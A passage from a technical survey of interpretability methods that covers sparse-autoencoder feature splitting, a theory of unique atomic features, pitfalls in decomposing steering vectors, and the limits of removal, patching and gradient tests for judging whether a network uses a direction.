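| Reconstruction error | 0.097 | 9.3% higher |
| Increase in the model's prediction loss | 2.5% | 3.1% |

In one example, the ordinary autoencoder had a single latent for the word "too", while the penalised one had separate latents for "too hot" and "me too".

Levinson considers several other explanations. Lower firing rates can't explain the drop in φ, because φ corrects for how often each latent is active and both autoencoders had the same L0. Latents that never activate can't explain it either, since the penalised autoencoder had none. Better reconstruction couldn't have raised the fuzzing score, because reconstruction got worse. The possibility that the latents merely became narrower is harder to dismiss. Levinson answers that splitting should produce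 ordinary latents that are active together with several distinct new ones, as with "too". But a latent for one narrow use of a word would show the same pattern, whether or not the network distinguishes that use.

Some of Levinson's results are also weaker than they look. Levinson says the reduction in φ grows steadily with λ₂, but at the highest λ₂, φ was 2.6 to 3.8% above the baseline. Four further ordinary autoencoders had an average φ of about 0.00215, and the reduction relative to them is about 2% instead of 7.5%. The single "too" latent had a fuzzing score of 0.73, higher than the 0.68 and 0.17 of the two latents that replaced it, although Levinson expects blended latents to score worse.

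Using the penalty also assumes an answer to the question about Einstein. If related features have overlapping directions, pushing the latents apart moves them away from the network's features. Levinson offers a similar explanation for the poor results at the highest λ₂.

### A theory of atomic features

All of this evidence comes from dictionaries that may have had too few latents or too low an L0. In October 2026, three researchers argued that a unique list could exist even though such dictionaries disagree. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, start from a single postulate, which is a strict version of the linear representation hypothesis. Every activation vector is exactly a sum of feature directions,

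h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_M a_M

in which at most K of the M values are nonzero for any text, and none is negative. The directions must also satisfy a condition that prevents features from cancelling out. For any list of values v with at most 2K nonzero entries, the sum of the directions weighted by v must have a length of at least γ|v|, where γ is a fixed positive number.

The number 2K comes from comparing two texts. Each has at most K active features, so their lists of feature values differ in at most 2K places. Under this condition, if the lists differ, the activation vectors differ too, so h determines the feature values. The three directions at 120 degrees in the first section would violate the condition if two could be active at once, because the three directions sum to zero.

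The theory also requires that, for every set of K features, the values in texts using only those features don't all fit into a finite number of subspaces with fewer than K dimensions. For example, if K = 2 and the features are French and cooking, their strengths f and c must vary enough that no finite number of lines through the origin contains every pair (f, c).

Given the postulate and this richness condition, their first theorem compares the true dictionary with any rival that also rebuilds every activation vector exactly and satisfies the same condition on its directions. If the rival has m elements and uses at most k at a time, then

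- k can't be smaller than K;
- if m = M and k = K, the rival is the same dictionary in a different order;
- if m is smaller than M, then k must be at least 2K.

So a rival can save on vocabulary only by using at least twice as many elements for some text.

The proof of the first two parts is easy to follow for K = 2. The texts that use only French and cooking fill a plane. There are finitely many ways to choose k elements from the rival, and each choice covers one flat slice of the space. By the richness condition, one choice must cover the whole plane, which takes at least two elements. If k = 2, one pair of the rival's elements spans exactly that plane, and another pair spans the plane of French and wine. The two planes meet only along the French direction, so the pairs must share an element that points along it. Repeating this for every feature gives the original dictionary. For the third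 part, Peng and colleagues show that if k is below 2K, each true feature can be matched with a different element of the rival, so the rival can't have fewer elements than the original dictionary. They used AI to prove the final versions of their theorems and published proofs that a computer can check.

The theorem is consistent with the coloured shapes example, which isn't rich because blue and square always have the value 1 when they are active. The composed dictionary was no larger than the factored one and had an L0 of 1 instead of 2 only because these values never varied. If blue could be 0.3 while square was 1, the composed dictionary couldn't rebuild the vector.

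### Why small dictionaries might still find true features

A real dictionary is smaller than M, has some error, and is learned from one particular collection of texts. Peng and colleagues' second theorem, the recovery principle, covers this case. Under this theorem, a dictionary with the right sparsity and nearly optimal error recovers the most common features first and keeps them as it grows.

They explain it with a game of inventing words. Suppose you look out of the window every day and see a tree beside a sidewalk. With a very small vocabulary, you might invent the word "sidewalktree". To describe a tree on its own, you would then need a second word, "nosidewalk", and would have to say "nosidewalk sidewalktree". Either vocabulary has two words, but with "tree" and "sidewalk" you can describe the lone tree in one word instead of two.

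The formal version has two main conditions. For every pair of features, some minimum share of the texts with the first must lack the second, and the values of the active features must be well spread out. Write pᵢ for the share of texts that contain feature i, and T(m) for the total of these shares over all features except the m most common. A dictionary of m latents then recovers feature i whenever

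pᵢ ≥ C T(m)

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on m or M. The guarantee is weak. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i², it covers a number of features proportional to √m. For 4,096 latents, √m is 64, and nobody has calculated the constant. Peng and colleagues' simulations recovered far more than the theorem promises.

A third theorem covers families in which a child feature, such as "dog", is active only together with its parent, "animal". It promises latents with the right activation patterns but not the right directions, because for any positive λ

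z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ = (z₁ + λz₂)a₁ + z₂(a₂ − λa₁)

If feature 1 is "animal" and feature 2 is "dog", both sides have an animal element and a dog element, and each element is active on exactly the same texts on both sides. But the dog direction on the right contains a negative amount of "animal", and the activations provide no basis for choosing one side over the other.

### Tests on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into one vector. They trained TopK autoencoders on 90 million texts, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents.

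The theory predicts that many features in a small dictionary will reappear in every larger one. For the Gemini model, 72.6% of the directions in the 4,096-latent dictionary had a match with a cosine of at least 0.7 in all five larger dictionaries, as did 69.4% for the Llama-based model. Comparing activation values instead of directions gave 59.7% and 66.4%.

It also predicts that dictionaries trained on different texts will share the features that are common in both. Dictionaries were trained on five different collections of text, and 26 to 59% of directions matched between pairs of them. For principal components, the directions along which the data vary most, the match rate was mostly 0% and never above 15%.

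The most surprising prediction is that a broad feature lost through splitting should return in a large enough dictionary. The table shows this for a Gemini feature that marks texts starting with the letter "a". For each dictionary and each two-letter beginning, it gives the share of texts that activated the best latent for "a".

| Latents | ab | ah | ap | as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
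| 2,048 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

Peng and colleagues explain the dip by comparing latents to molecules and true features to atoms. When a parent feature and its children share only one latent, that latent is mostly the parent with a little of each child. With a few more latents, each one combines the parent with one child, and none is active for the whole family. With enough latents, the parent and each child have their own. Peng and colleagues treated the largest dictionary's directions as the atoms and found that the middle dictionary's latent for "ab" was 0.85 times the "ab" atom plus 0.36 times the "a" atom.

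This gives a different reading of the Einstein result. The GPT-2 dictionary had about 42 active latents on an average input. If the theory is right, that was too few, so one latent combined "Einstein" with "science" and "German" even if the network has all three as separate features. In the Gemini dictionaries, latents for two related beginnings did become less alike as dictionary size increased, with their median cosine falling from 0.144 at about 32,000 latents to 0.008 at about 131,000. A meta-autoencoder trained on the largest dictionaries would be a good test of this reading.

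### How strong the case is

The tests favour the theory over the view that autoencoders find arbitrary directions, but they don't show that the recurring directions are atoms. A latent for an equal mixture of French and cooking in the small dictionary could count as the same feature as a latent for French alone in a larger one, because their cosine of 0.71 is just above the threshold of 0.7. Comparing activation values has the same weakness, because the sum of two independent, equally variable features has a correlation of 0.71 with each of them.

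The finding that latents have a match in every larger dictionary also concerns common features. Roughly 2,900 latents in each 4,096-latent dictionary have such a match, a number equal to about 2% of the latents in the largest dictionary. This is compatible with the low agreement Paulo and Belrose found for large dictionaries, since the theory predicts that only the most common features will be stable.

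The number of active latents explains the return of the "a" feature more simply than dictionary size does. In the main runs, that number rose from 32 in the smallest dictionaries to 128 in the largest. When Peng and colleagues ran the smaller dictionaries with as many active latents as the largest, the dip disappeared. They conclude that splitting may come mainly from too few active latents (too low an L0). This fits their theory, which requires the right sparsity, but it removes the best evidence that lost features return because of size alone.

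The assumptions matter more for judging a candidate direction. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that two features that always occur together can't be separated. Conjunctions have the same problem. If a network has features for French and cooking and a third for French cooking, the third is never active without the first. The richness condition then fails, because no text activates the French cooking feature without the French one. The uniqueness theorem therefore gives no guarantee for the kind of feature the researcher wants to identify. The theorem on families doesn't cover this case either, because it gives each child one parent and French cooking has two.

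Real activations may not be exactly sparse. The recovery theorem assumes that every text has exactly K active features, though simulations suggest that recovery can still work when this is only roughly true. Shi and colleagues report a fit by Engels and others for one layer of Gemma 2 9B, in which the unexplained variance levels off at 18.6% however large the dictionary is. That figure is an extrapolation, and the autoencoders may account for some of it, but it could also mean that part of the activation vector isn't a sparse sum. Strictly, no finite collection of texts can be rich either, because finitely many points always fit on finitely many lines.

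Even if all the assumptions held, the theorem would identify the most efficient description of the activations, which might not be the one later layers use. In the earlier example of animals and attributes, the most efficient description would be in terms of animals, although some circuits use the attributes.

### Decomposing a given direction

Feeding a candidate direction into a published sparse autoencoder to see which latents become active gives a misleading result. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) show why in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* Their main example was a steering vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, which they calculated by averaging the difference in Gemma 2 2B's activations across 340 pairs of prompts.

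They fed this vector and a vector of zeros separately into a published autoencoder for the same layer, and the results were almost identical. The strongest latent had a value of 95.0 for the steering vector and 89.1 for the zeros, and the second strongest had 36.3 and 35.9. The list of active latents therefore reflected the autoencoder and gave almost no information about corrigibility.

The cause is the constant cᵢ that an autoencoder adds to each readout. Activation vectors from real prompts share a large common part, which has a strongly negative readout for the strongest latent here. Training had set that latent's constant to about 86 to cancel this negative readout. Subtracting one set of activations from another removes the common part, so the constant activates the latent by itself. Scaling the steering vector up to the length of a normal activation vector doesn't help, because the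 common part is still missing.

A second problem is that latents can't have negative values, but some features are often weaker in one group of texts than in the other, so the difference between the groups includes decreases. Of the latents that were active on the corrigibility prompts, 51.2% were more active on the prompts without the behaviour. The autoencoder sets such latents to zero, and it can also wrongly activate other latents in their place. For example, one latent was active mainly on the prompts without the behaviour, so the steering vector pointed away from it. Another latent was rarely active on either kind of prompt, but its cosine with the first was −0.82. The steering vector therefore pointed towards the second latent, and the autoencoder counted it as part of corrigibility.

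Researchers can avoid the first problem by using only the dictionary's directions and searching for a few that add up to the candidate. Hiramatsu and colleagues avoided it by training a new autoencoder on the differences. Mayne and colleagues suggest running each original activation vector through the autoencoder, then subtracting the latents' values for one group from those for the other. This would address both problems, because the autoencoder would receive only the kind of input it was trained on and the resulting values could be negative. However, the autoencoder's errors would enter twice, and Mayne and colleagues left the method for future work.

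A decomposition can add up correctly without being unique, because a dictionary with more directions than dimensions can rebuild most candidates in many ways. Peng and colleagues' condition singles out one decomposition only when the candidate is a sum of at most K features. The difference between two texts' activations can involve 2K features, and a difference of means over hundreds of texts can involve many more.

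The result also depends on which latents the dictionary has. Suppose the French cooking candidate is in fact a mixture of French and cooking. A dictionary with separate latents for French and for cooking would split it in two, while a dictionary with a composed "French cooking" latent would return it as one element. A researcher should therefore repeat the decomposition with dictionaries that differ in size, L0 and random start, and give little weight to a split that appears in only one dictionary.

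## Testing whether the network uses the direction

Even a dictionary that recovered every feature in a layer wouldn't show which directions later layers use. To find out, researchers change the activations during a run and measure how the output changes. If a change along the candidate direction alters the behaviour as expected, the network responds to something along that direction, but the direction may be a mixture of features, only one of which causes the effect.

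### Removal, addition and patching

Researchers mostly use three interventions. In this table, v is the candidate direction scaled to length 1, h is the activation vector for the current text, and h_A is the activation vector for another text, A.

| Intervention | New activation vector | What an expected effect supports |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | h − (v·h)v | The network needs something along v for this behaviour |
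| Addition | h + αv | Something along v is enough to cause the behaviour |
| Patching | h + (v·h_A − v·h)v | The difference between the two texts along v is enough to carry the behaviour from one to the other |

Removal sets the readout to zero, but real text may never produce a readout of zero, so researchers often set it to its average instead. Addition with a large α may also give a readout that real text never produces. Patching uses a readout from a real text but combines it with the rest of another text's activations, and real text may never produce that combination.

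### Why a mixture passes

Suppose the candidate is the sum of two feature directions, w₁ + w₂. Adding α times the candidate gives

h + α(w₁ + w₂) = (f₁ + α)w₁ + (f₂ + α)w₂ + …

so both features rise by α. If α is small, an output y changes by approximately

Δy ≈ α(g·w₁ + g·w₂)

where g is the gradient of y, a list of how fast y changes with each entry of h. The sum is the same whether the first feature causes the whole effect, the second does, or each causes half. If the model switches to French when a researcher adds the French cooking direction, the French feature alone could explain it.

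A sharper test splits the candidate into its parts, d = a w₁ + b w₂ + r, where r is the residual from the orthogonality test. The researcher adds a w₁ alone, b w₂ alone, both together, and r alone, and compares each effect with that of d. The next table shows this comparison for the toy network, starting from a text that is neither French nor about cooking. The candidate is e₁ + e₂ + e₃, which is how French cooking texts differ from such a text on the separate-feature account. The rows differ in what the later layers are assumed to compute.

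| Later layers compute | Add e₁ | Add e₂ | Add e₁ + e₂ | Add e₃ | Add the whole candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The French readout | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| French plus cooking | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| The amount by which French plus cooking exceeds 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| The readout along e₃ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The whole candidate has an effect in every row, but only in the last does the effect come from a separate French cooking feature.

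The third row shows why the researcher also needs to add the two neighbours together. A later neuron combines French and cooking, although this layer has no direction for the combination. Neither neighbour has an effect alone, and neither does the residual, so without the joint test the researcher might suspect a missing feature. A threshold in the final answer can produce the same pattern, but this is less likely if the researcher measures the probability of an answer and not just which answer the model gives.

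Which behaviours the researcher measures also matters. For the French cooking direction, they could record the language of the output, its subject, and whether it names French dishes, since the component features should affect each one differently. They should also compare the residual's effect with the effects of random vectors of the same length, because sampling error can make the residual long, and a long enough push in any direction may disrupt the model.

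### Decodable but not needed

This line of work goes back to *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020), which removed properties from BERT's activations and measured how the model's behaviour changed. It tested, for example, whether BERT needs a word's part of speech to predict words. The paper found no correlation between how well a probe could read a property and how important that property was for the task.

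A removal should be complete, leaving no information about the property, and selective, leaving everything else alone. Removing a probe's direction can fail on both counts. In the recipe example, the directions for "recipe" and "quantities" were w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0.6, 0.8), and the exact probe for recipes was (1, −0.75). Removing the probe's direction from f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ leaves

h′ = (f₂ + 0.6 f₁) w₂

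The removal is incomplete because h′ still varies with f₁, and it isn't selective because it adds 0.6 units of "quantities" to every recipe. If the model now behaves differently, either change could be responsible. A complete and selective removal uses the probe only to measure f₁ and then subtracts f₁w₁, which requires knowing both the reading direction and the feature direction.

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) reports removal tests on π₀.₅ and other robot-control models. In π₀.₅, linear probes predicted the robot's movements with an R² of 0.97 to 0.98. When the researchers removed the probes' directions during a run, the robot failed at its tasks. These failures are better evidence that the model uses the directions than the probes' accuracy is. But the paper's account of the test gives no success rates and no comparison with removing random directions,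 so general damage to the model could also explain the failures.

The written instruction was just as easy to decode. Probes on late layers identified its type with over 99% accuracy in every model that takes instructions, yet the robots often behaved much the same without one. When the scene made the goal clear, the model OpenVLA-OFT completed 96% of tasks with an empty instruction and 100% with the correct one. On tasks where the scene allowed several goals, emptying the instruction reduced its success rate from 98% to 12%. A researcher who emptied the instruction only in scenes with a clear goal would wrongly conclude that the model never uses it.

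Removal can also miss a feature that the network stores in several places. When Grant and colleagues removed single sparse autoencoder latents, between 28% and 92% of concept-task pairs showed no effect, depending on the model. They take this as a sign that several latents carry each concept.

Patching experiments on π₀.₅ show how a successful intervention can have two explanations. Researchers recorded the model's activations during one task and copied them into two late layers while the robot faced another. In 99.6% of runs, the robot's movements followed the first task more closely than the second. Random vectors of the same length gave about 50%, which is chance. But the object to pick up and its position had always changed together, as French and cooking do in a mixture, so the copied activations might have represented either one. In trials with a real robot arm, the researchers moved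 the object 10 to 15 centimetres after making the recording, and the arm went to the old position all 50 times.

Bhardwaj and colleagues tried to steer task progress in π₀.₅ by adding the direction of their accurate early-layer probe to the activations until the probe read 20% further into the task. Probes on later layers showed no change, and the robot's actions came no closer to those it should take at the later point. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that progress isn't steerable. It seems safer to conclude only that progress can't be steered along this direction. An accurate probe can give a poor direction for steering, as in the recipe example, and the model might still use progress represented along another direction.

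### The parts of a truth direction

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, began with a direction that affects behaviour and asked which autoencoder latents carry the effect. They used Bürger and colleagues' general truth direction, t_G, estimated in layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They gave the model Bürger and colleagues' factual statements and told it to reply "True" or "False", but to answer incorrectly.

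The researchers ranked the 16,384 latents of a published autoencoder twice, once by alignment and once by gradient. Alignment is the size of t_G·dᵢ, where dᵢ is the direction that latent i adds. The gradient measures how strongly a small change in the latent's activation value would shift the model's preference between "True" and "False". Only 12 latents were in the top 100 of both rankings, though chance alone would give fewer than one.

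They then removed sets of 16 latents by subtracting each latent's contribution from the activations. The table shows averages over five runs of 600 statements. The last column gives the relative change in the readout along t_G.

| Removed | Answers that changed | Change in readout |
|---|---|---|
| The whole direction t_G | 18.1% | all of it |
| 16 latents chosen by alignment and activation together | 17.6% | 0.40 |
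| 16 latents high in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| 16 latents most aligned with t_G | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| 16 latents with the largest gradients | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| 16 random latents | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The model always gave a valid answer, so the changes weren't a general breakdown. The latents most aligned with the probe had about half the effect of the latents high in both rankings, even though deleting them removed more than twice as much of the activation vector's length. Alignment is therefore a poor guide to which latents matter. The gap narrowed when the researchers derived the rankings from one half of the statements and tested removal on the other. In that test, the latents high in both rankings changed 12.2% of answers, and an equal number of other latents aligned with the probe changed 8.5%.

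The paper's title suggests a wider gap between reading and use than these results support. A latent contributes aᵢ(t_G·dᵢ) to the readout, where aᵢ is its activation value, so alignment alone doesn't determine how much it contributes on real texts. The set of latents chosen by both alignment and activation had nearly the same effect as the whole direction, and choosing it required only information about the probe.

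Tiwari and colleagues say that the latents high in both rankings recover two thirds of the direction's effect. The last column gives reason to doubt this, because removing those latents changed the readout along t_G by only about 5%, whereas removing t_G eliminated it. Much of the latents' effect may therefore come from the parts of their directions at right angles to t_G. The researchers could check by removing only the part of each latent that lies along t_G, then only the rest.

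The paper also treats the way the answers changed as a sign of real control. On 800 statements, removing the shared latents turned 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". But the model had answered "True" 710 times before the removal, so there were few "False" answers to change. The removal changed 12% of the original "True" answers and 4% of the original "False" ones. The model's factual accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so the removal didn't restore honest answers. A feature that simply favours the word "True" would fit these results about as well as one for truth.

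The list of latents also depends on the probe. For a logistic regression on the same data, training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100% as the researchers varied the penalty on large weights. Yet the 30 latents with the largest weights under the strongest penalty barely overlapped with those chosen without a penalty. The researchers used t_G because it has no penalty to set. The experiment covers only one direction in one layer. A few latents could carry the effect of t_G either because t_G is a mixture of features or because the dictionary splits a single truth feature.

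### The patching illusion

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) describes one way patching can mislead. Patching along the sum of two directions can change the output even if the network uses neither for the property. The first direction tracks the property but has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, meaning that changing the activations along it would affect the output, but they stay constant on normal texts.

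Suppose two entries of the activation vector are (z, 0), where z is +1 for French texts and −1 for English ones. Of these two entries, later layers use only the second, which is always 0, so the pair contributes nothing to the output. Information about the language reaches the output by another route. The candidate direction is v = (1, 1)/√2.

A researcher patches along v from a French text, (1, 0), into an English one, (−1, 0). The readouts are 1/√2 and −1/√2, so the patch adds √2 v, which is (1, 1):

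(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

Patching along the direction raises the second entry from 0 to 1, which changes the output. Patching the first entry alone gives (1, 0), which has no effect, and patching the second alone replaces 0 with 0. Copying both entries from the French text also has no effect. The patch along one direction changes the output when replacing both entries doesn't, because it creates a vector that no real text produces.

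This can also happen with subspaces of several dimensions, since a researcher can combine the two ingredients with other directions that hardly vary with the property. The risk is greatest when a program searches for the direction. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes *distributed alignment search*, which uses gradient descent to find activations that correspond to a variable in a proposed algorithm. It scores candidates by comparing the network's output after a patch with the algorithm's output after the matching change. A search for a high score may find a sum like v, because v works better than either of its parts.

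*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) objects that the definition of an illusion also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. Suppose a network has two real features, z with the direction (1, 1) and q with the direction (0, 1), and q always equals −z in the data. The activations are then z(1, 1) − z(0, 1) = (z, 0), as in the example above. But v now points along the real feature z, and the patch raises z while leaving q unchanged. The second entry was dormant only because the two features always cancelled there. A researcher couldn't tell this network from the one with no such features by looking at the layer's activations, and would have to examine how earlier layers compute them.

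Wu and colleagues also attribute the illusions that Makelov and colleagues found in practice to how Makelov's group trained and evaluated its method. This affects how often we should expect illusions, but it doesn't change the arithmetic. A successful patch along a direction found by search is weak evidence that the network uses that direction, unless the researcher also patches its parts and the whole activation vector. If patching the direction works but patching the whole vector doesn't, the effect may depend on an unnatural combination. If patching the parts separately doesn't work but patching the whole vector does, the network may combine the parts, as in the table's third row.

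### A direction that activations do not reveal

All these tests start from a candidate direction. In the earlier example of ten neurons that jointly approximate x², examining the activations would probably never reveal the right direction, because the activations have ten dimensions and the next step uses only one direction.

Three neurons are enough to show the problem. For x between 0 and 3, let them compute

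max(0, x),  max(0, x − 1),  max(0, x − 2)

and let the next step weight them by 1, 2 and 2. When x is 1, 2 or 3, the activations are (1, 0, 0), (2, 1, 0) and (3, 2, 1), and the weighted sums are 1, 4 and 9. Between whole numbers, the result is never off by more than 0.25. The useful direction is (1, 2, 2), but nothing in the activations singles it out. For whole numbers from 0 to 3, the direction of greatest variation has a cosine of 0.81 with it.

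A researcher could look up the weights in such a small network. The harder version has 40,000 neurons that compute 80,000 functions in overlapping groups of ten, so each neuron helps compute 20 functions on average. A decomposition of the activations could find many directions that clearly relate to the right inputs but miss the directions that later layers use. The directions it finds might still look like good features to a researcher who reads the texts that activate them most.

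### Gradients and later weights

In the small example, the gradient of the output with respect to the three activations is (1, 2, 2) on every input, so it reveals the useful direction immediately. Gradients can also screen many candidate directions without a separate run for each, because the product g·v estimates the effect of a small step along v.

But a layer that feeds many later computations has many gradients. If later layers use French and cooking separately and to the same extent, the gradients may vary equally along e₁ and e₂, with no correlation between the two. In that case, e₁ and e₂ are no better as principal components of the gradients than e₁ + e₂ and e₁ − e₂. The gradients identify the plane the network uses, but not the two feature directions within it.

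Wang and colleagues use gradients to ask how strongly the training objective depends on a probe's direction. They take the gradient of the model's next-word prediction loss for many words and compute the share of its squared length that lies along v:

share = Σ(v·g)² / Σ|g|²

A random direction in a space with d dimensions captures 1/d of the total on average. The score is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the share to 1/d, so a score of 3 means eight times the chance level. The researchers then subtract the score of a probe trained on a control task like Hewitt and Liang's, and call the result Concept Energy. For properties with several classes, they use the subspace spanned by the probe's weights instead of one direction.

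For 11 of the 12 properties in Pythia-410M and 9 of the 12 in Pythia-1B, Concept Energy reached its first clear peak during training before the steepest rise in the probe's selectivity. For properties such as part of speech, Concept Energy then declined while probes continued to read the property well.

That decline doesn't show that the model stopped using those properties. The loss gradient measures how a small change would affect the model's errors, and it becomes small when the model confidently predicts the right word, even if a feature was essential to the prediction. A candidate that mixes two useful features can also score well and look useful in its own right. If the gradients along e₁ and e₂ are uncorrelated, the share along (e₁ + e₂)/√2 is the average of their shares.

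Gradients also describe only small changes. A neuron that responds when French plus cooking exceeds 1.5 has a gradient of zero on a French news report, where the sum is 1. Adding the cooking direction would still activate it. In the truth experiment, removing the latents with the largest gradients had less effect than removing those high in both rankings.

Reading the weights of later layers avoids some of these problems. If a next-layer neuron has weights e₁ + e₂ and a threshold of 1.5, the researcher can see that it combines French and cooking, even without a text that activates it. This is much harder in a language model, because many later layers read the same activation vector and transform it further. Another limitation is that a weight vector shows what one neuron reads, which may be a mixture if several neurons share the computation.

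### Transcoders and weight decomposition

A transcoder is trained to predict the output of part of a network from that part's input, using a few active latents, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs its own input. In the x² example, a transcoder can ignore the unused directions among the ten neurons, because only the value they jointly produce affects its error. It may still need several latents to approximate the curve, and each latent would then look like a separate feature.

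Transcoders can learn the same mixtures as sparse autoencoders. If part of a network passes colour and shape on unchanged, training favours a single "blue square" latent for the same reason it does in an autoencoder. Transcoders can also learn patterns that the network doesn't use. If the data lie on a curve and the network only rotates the space, a transcoder may divide the curve into short segments, as an autoencoder would.

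Other methods split the trained weights into components, with the aim of explaining each output using only a few of them. In their survey, Shi and colleagues grade the results of these methods on the same six levels of claim they use for probes, sparse dictionaries and transcoders. A claim about a weight component therefore also needs an intervention to reach the upper levels.

The weights alone don't determine how to split them. Suppose the next layer adds an output vector p for French and another, q, for cooking. Its weight matrix is M = p e₁ᵀ + q e₂ᵀ, which also equals

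M = ½(p + q)(e₁ + e₂)ᵀ + ½(p − q)(e₁ − e₂)ᵀ

The first form has one component for French and one for cooking, while the second has one for their sum and one for their difference. A text that is only in French requires one component in the first form and two in the second. For a French cooking text with f = c = 1, the difference is zero, so the first form requires two components and the second requires one. If French and cooking nearly always occur together in the data, a method designed to use few active components will produce the second form and treat the mixture as a single feature. The researcher can correct this by including texts with only one of the properties, but that again requires knowing which two properties to separate.
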